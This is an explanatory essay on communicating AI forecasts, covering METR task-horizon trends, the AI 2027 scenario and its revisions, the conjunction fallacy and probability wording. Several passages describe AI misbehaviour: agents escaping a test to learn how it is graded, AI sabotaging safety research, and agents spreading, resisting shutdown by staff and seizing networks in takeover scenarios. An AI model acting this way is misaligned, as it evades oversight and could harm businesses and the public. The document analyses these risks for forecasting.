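Naam finds a larger gap at 80% success. He calculates that agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons expected from test scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Those multiples are rough, because he inferred the expected horizons from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's own tests of the models. But OpenAI's figures show a gap in the same direction, and a tenfold gap between newcomers and specialists could explain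 part of the difference.

He also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the tests suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures only partly support this. In October its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. The length they can handle at that modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with METR's trend. Naam reports far slower growth at an 80% success rate between June and October. Both can be true if agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones. Researchers may also have changed the tasks they give the agents, which would distort either comparison.

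### One sentence rewritten

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that "AI is advancing at a lightning pace". He supported this by saying that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The comparison gives a sense of direction, but a reader can't use it to work out what will happen next or to show later that he was wrong. A version with numbers could read:

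In August 2025, the best public AI model could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person three hours. By September 2026, the best model could complete about half of those that take a working week. METR, a nonprofit, publishes the test results. If the task length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about eight working weeks by September 2027. At the slower average pace since 2019, it will reach about three. If the best public model can't do half of the three-week tasks by then, progress will have slowed. The test tasks are clearly defined and can be marked by a computer, and the model still fails about half of them. Real work is harder. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That figure covers only AI research, not work such as accounting or nursing.

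The paragraph is much longer than Amodei's sentence, but a newspaper reader would not have to look up any technical terms. It leaves out how likely the eight-week outcome is, which a speaker should add. Each of its figures depends on a choice, and other reasonable choices would change the message.

| Wording | Choice | What another choice would give |
|---|---|---|
| "About half" | 50% success | About a working day instead of a week at 80%, if Astra's results fall off as Mythos Preview's did |
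| "A working week" | The figure reported in November, taken as 40 hours | Two working days, from METR's figure for Mythos Preview |
| "Every four months" | A rounded recent pace | Ten weeks by September 2027 at 3.6 months, or 17 weeks at 89 days |
| "By September 2027" | One year ahead | 64 weeks by September 2028, if nothing slows the trend |
| "Two to four hours" | OpenAI's success rate of 46% | About 16 minutes, by Naam's estimate for 80% success |
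| "Can't do half of the three-week tasks" | The slow pace since 2019 as the point of failure | A stricter test, such as five weeks, which the forecast would be more likely to fail |

The forecast stops after one year because an error in the doubling time compounds. If a speaker assumed a doubling time of four months and the true one was seven, the forecast would be too high by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 6 after two.

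The step from test tasks to real work is the least certain, so the paragraph gives only a present-day figure for real work. A bolder speaker could project that figure forward. If real tasks stay 10 to 20 times shorter than test tasks, eight weeks on the tests would correspond to two to four days of real AI research by September 2027, still at a success rate of about half. The figure would be lower if Naam is right that the gap is widening. The speaker would have to say that she is assuming a constant gap and that her estimate of it comes from a single company.

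Other employers can measure the gap too. A payroll company could pick 50 jobs its staff finished last month, note how long each took, and give them to an agent with the same instructions. If the agent completes half of the one-hour jobs and almost none of the longer ones, the company's starting figure is one hour. It can repeat the test in four months to see whether that figure has doubled.

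## Scenarios, ranges and probability words

A trend line can suggest that AI will complete eight-week programming tasks by September 2027. It can't show what people will use such a system for, what happens if it does something nobody asked for, or how much confidence the line deserves. A speaker can describe possible events in a scenario, a story about how they might unfold, and express confidence with a range or a word such as "likely".

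### A forecast written as a story

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published online in April 2025 by a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

The story advances a few months at a time, then month by month once it reaches 2027. In mid-2025, AI agents order burritos and often bungle tasks. By early 2026, a fictional company called OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster with AI's help. Late that year, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In 2027, China steals OpenBrain's model, AI takes over building AI, and staff see signs that the newest system is sabotaging safety research. A committee then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending,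 OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, and people are lucky enough to keep control.

The scenario reached far more people than its authors expected. Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), a podcast from the law and national security publication Lawfare, came out within two weeks of the scenario. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Few technical forecasts reach a vice president, but reading it didn't commit Vance to anything, and President Trump later rejected Amodei's proposal for a slowdown.

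### How the title became a prediction

From the start, the press described the scenario as both a forecast and fiction. For example, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it "a detailed fictional scenario". Both descriptions are fair, because the scenario's details are invented but its stated goal was "predictive accuracy".

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's title helped to focus people on the date more than its authors had anticipated. When they published it, 2027 was their *mode* for AGI, the single year they thought most likely. Their *medians*, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were later.

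A forecaster's most likely year (the mode) and the year by which she thinks the chance reaches 50% (the median) can be years apart. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% each in 2029 and 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and "never". Her mode is 2027. Her median is 2030, because the chances add up to 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. She can truthfully give either year as her forecast, and she also thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

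When the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts, several newspapers, including the Guardian, compared the old mode with a new median. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, this made the change look larger than it was. The project accepts some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. The table shows how the medians moved. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

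| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than expected.

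In November Kokotajlo changed his mind again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", with only "it seems like" as a hedge. An intelligence explosion is very fast, runaway recursive self-improvement. He had good reason to complain when newspapers left out his uncertainty, but readers can't tell from this sentence how uncertain he was either. METR's report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic was the new evidence behind many such changes of mind. Outsiders can't check the report properly because Anthropic removed the most important data to protect its trade secrets.

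These changes don't make the dates worthless, since Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 when his median was 2030. But within 19 months his central date moved more than two years later and then earlier again, so a single year is a poor basis for a plan.

### Grading the story

A detailed scenario lets its authors measure how far reality has fallen behind it, an advantage that the newspapers mostly ignored. If a test score rises from 40 to 60 in one year in the scenario but takes 18 months to do so in reality, progress on that test is two-thirds as fast as predicted.

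Progress in 2025, averaged over many such measures, ran at about 65% of the story's pace, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the figure to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculated that at 75% of the story's pace, a company would have AI by mid-2027 that it would rather keep than its human programmers. They also listed mistakes. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but this had not happened. Their biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

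An average can hide the most important measure. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that the authors' own estimate of this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the authors replied that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and that the figure was low mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been in April 2025. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the scenario's most important number is the hardest for outsiders to check.

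### Why detail persuades

Lifland told AXRP that people find a scenario "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Working out the details also shows writers what they don't know, which a speech about "managing the risks" would not do. Lifland and his colleagues tried to write a hopeful ending in which a slowdown of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't produce one that seemed realistic.

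Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true. Lifland put the chance that AI would develop the particular goals it has in *AI 2027* at perhaps 10–20%. Yet readers tend to think a more detailed story is more likely, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983.

In one study, 115 professional forecasters made predictions about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and their average answer was 0.47%. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.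 Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

The same thing could easily happen with a warning about AI. The probabilities here are invented:

| Story | Chance of the added detail | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a test | | 30% |
| ... and nobody notices for a day | 50% | 15% |
| ... and they spread through a flaw in home routers | 20% | 3% |

The last version is the easiest to picture, but it is a tenth as likely as the first. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be right as a whole, even when the detail itself seems safe. If a story contains ten independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

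If agents escape and spread through office printers, the router story was wrong, but the warning about escaping agents was right. It would be unfair to reject the warning because the story was wrong. To guard against this, a speaker should give the probability of the general claim, then introduce the story as one way it could happen. A second story with a different route would make this clearer. Lifland and his colleagues wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were.

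A scenario that left out everything unlikely would also be misleading. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most probable next step would never include it. But the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%, so a scenario with no surprises is improbable.

Tversky and Kahneman asked people a question about heart attacks. When people estimated percentages, about two-thirds wrongly rated two traits together as more common than one of them alone. Only about a quarter did so when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. "In about 3 of 100 possible futures" may therefore work better than "a 3% chance", though a set of possible futures is harder to picture than a group of patients.

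### Several paths to 2030

A range shows uncertainty more openly than a story can. *AI 2027* gives a range in a note beside the main text, where it is easy to miss. According to the note, AI's progress in 2027 from research assistant to better than any human could plausibly go five times faster or slower, so what takes a year in the story might take about ten weeks or five years.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, leads with a range of plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example if companies run short of data or electricity. It could also continue at about its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research. The report gives a cause for each path, so readers know what to watch. It came out in February. In November, METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, which is evidence for the fastest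 path but doesn't show that the acceleration will last until 2030.

Forecasters differ more than this short list suggests. A few weeks after Kokotajlo's announcement, Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". According to Mother Jones, even most people who fear an AI takeover think the worst dangers are a few years away rather than months. In a 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers, the estimated chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

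Some of this disagreement comes only from how the question is worded. When the same survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median moved from 2047 to 2116, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* found that definitions of "transformative AI" also vary, from the reorganisation of some industries to a change bigger than the industrial revolution.

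Forecasts can also rest on different assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible. If AGI comes late because governments slow the companies down, that won't make the forecast wrong. To interpret a date, a listener needs to know what event it refers to and whether the forecaster assumed that anyone would try to delay it.

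Once a reader knows that the forecasts are about the same event, a wide range is still useful to her. A homeowner whose plumber says the boiler will last between one and ten years can start saving for a new one, rather than replacing it immediately or ignoring the problem for a decade. Zvi makes the same point about AI, arguing that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives by 2027 or later.

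She should also be careful with averages. If half a panel expects AGI in 2028 and the other half in 2050, the average is 2039, a year nobody on the panel chose. Reporting the two camps and their reasons would be more honest.

### "Likely" and "very likely"

Most speakers describe their uncertainty with a word, and people interpret these words very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the phrase, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

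The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve this by defining its probability words. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested the system in 2009 by giving 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report. Readers' estimates differed from the official meanings even when they could see the table of definitions. Their estimates were closer to 50%, so they took "very likely" to be less certain than the scientists intended and "very unlikely" to be more probable.

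Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In 2014 Budescu and other colleagues reported the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. Adding these few characters greatly reduced misreading but did not eliminate it.

No lab leader uses a defined scale for probability words, so readers had to guess what probability Anthropic meant by "we expect". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, has used both a vague phrase and a number. Mother Jones quotes him as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people, or that someone or something will overthrow the government, within six months. A reader could take that to mean 5% or 50%. In 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), his view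 is that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That estimate has a number and a condition, but no date.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

A leader may worry that people will stop listening if she admits how unsure she is. In a 2020 paper, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read facts such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, presented as a single figure, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment used a real article on the BBC News website.

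People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numerical range or a vague statement. The range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, and the vague statement reduced it more. So a leader who says "between 5% and 15%" probably loses less trust than one who says "nobody can be certain".

This may not apply to AI, because the experiments dealt with facts about the present that a statistics office had measured. Amodei would be guessing about the future while running a company that people suspect of exaggerating. People might see a range from him as honest, or as a way to avoid being wrong. But nearly half of Americans already say they have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, so he has little trust to lose among them.

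### A warning rewritten

In his botnet warning, Amodei said that within 6–12 months "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet". The probabilities and thresholds below are made up to show what these tools can add to that warning.

> If AI companies keep improving their models at this year's pace and don't get better at containing the agents they test, it is likely (60–80%) that by September 2027 the best agents will be able to seize a tenth of the computers in a large test network and hold them for a week while engineers try to remove them. It is unlikely (5–15%) that agents will do this on the real internet by then without instructions. For a real attack, the agents would first have to escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. They would then have to break into computers faster than the owners could repair the flaws, and leave copies of their tools behind so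 that switching off the lab's machines no longer stopped them. They could do this without hating anyone, since the agents in July were only trying to find out how a test would be marked. Businesses would lose the use of their computers, and the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The warning signs are another escape despite the new safeguards, agents that hold a test network for more than a day, and agents that try to stop staff from shutting them down. If the best agents can't hold even one computer in a hundred in September 2027, the estimate of their abilities was too high. If companies slow down or contain their agents better, the chance of a real attack falls to 1–5%. All these percentages are personal judgements, not measurements.

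The rewrite gives one probability for what agents will be able to do and another for what they will do. Researchers can use a test network to settle the forecast about ability, even if no real attack ever happens.

The sign about resisting staff comes from Christiano. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and were not aiming to take over completely. If agents in a later incident treated people as obstacles, the danger would have grown even if the damage was small.

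People rarely state in advance what would change their minds, though doing so is not difficult. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum writer graded a well-known essay that had predicted AGI by 2027, and listed the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

Much of the advice behind the rewrite comes from other subjects.

| Part of the warning | Evidence that it helps | Subject of the evidence |
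|---|---|---|
| Starting from a real incident | Engagious's dial tests, which had no control group | AI |
| Numbers printed beside "likely" and "unlikely" | Budescu and colleagues' experiments | Climate change |
| Numerical ranges instead of vague caveats | Van der Bles and colleagues' experiments | Official statistics and similar facts |
| A general claim with its own probability, apart from the story | Tversky and Kahneman's experiments | Politics, health and other everyday judgements |
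| Conditions, early signs and a test of failure | No experiment; the grading of *AI 2027* shows that such claims can be checked | AI |

The climate results are the safest to apply to AI, because people in many countries misread probability words in the same way, and warnings about AI use words like "likely" too. The results on trust are the riskiest to apply, because they depend on who is speaking. The conditions and the test of failure are justified without an experiment, because nobody could tell in September 2027 whether the warning had been right without them. But the rewritten warning is about four times as long as Amodei's sentence, and a listener who stops halfway will learn less from it than from his.
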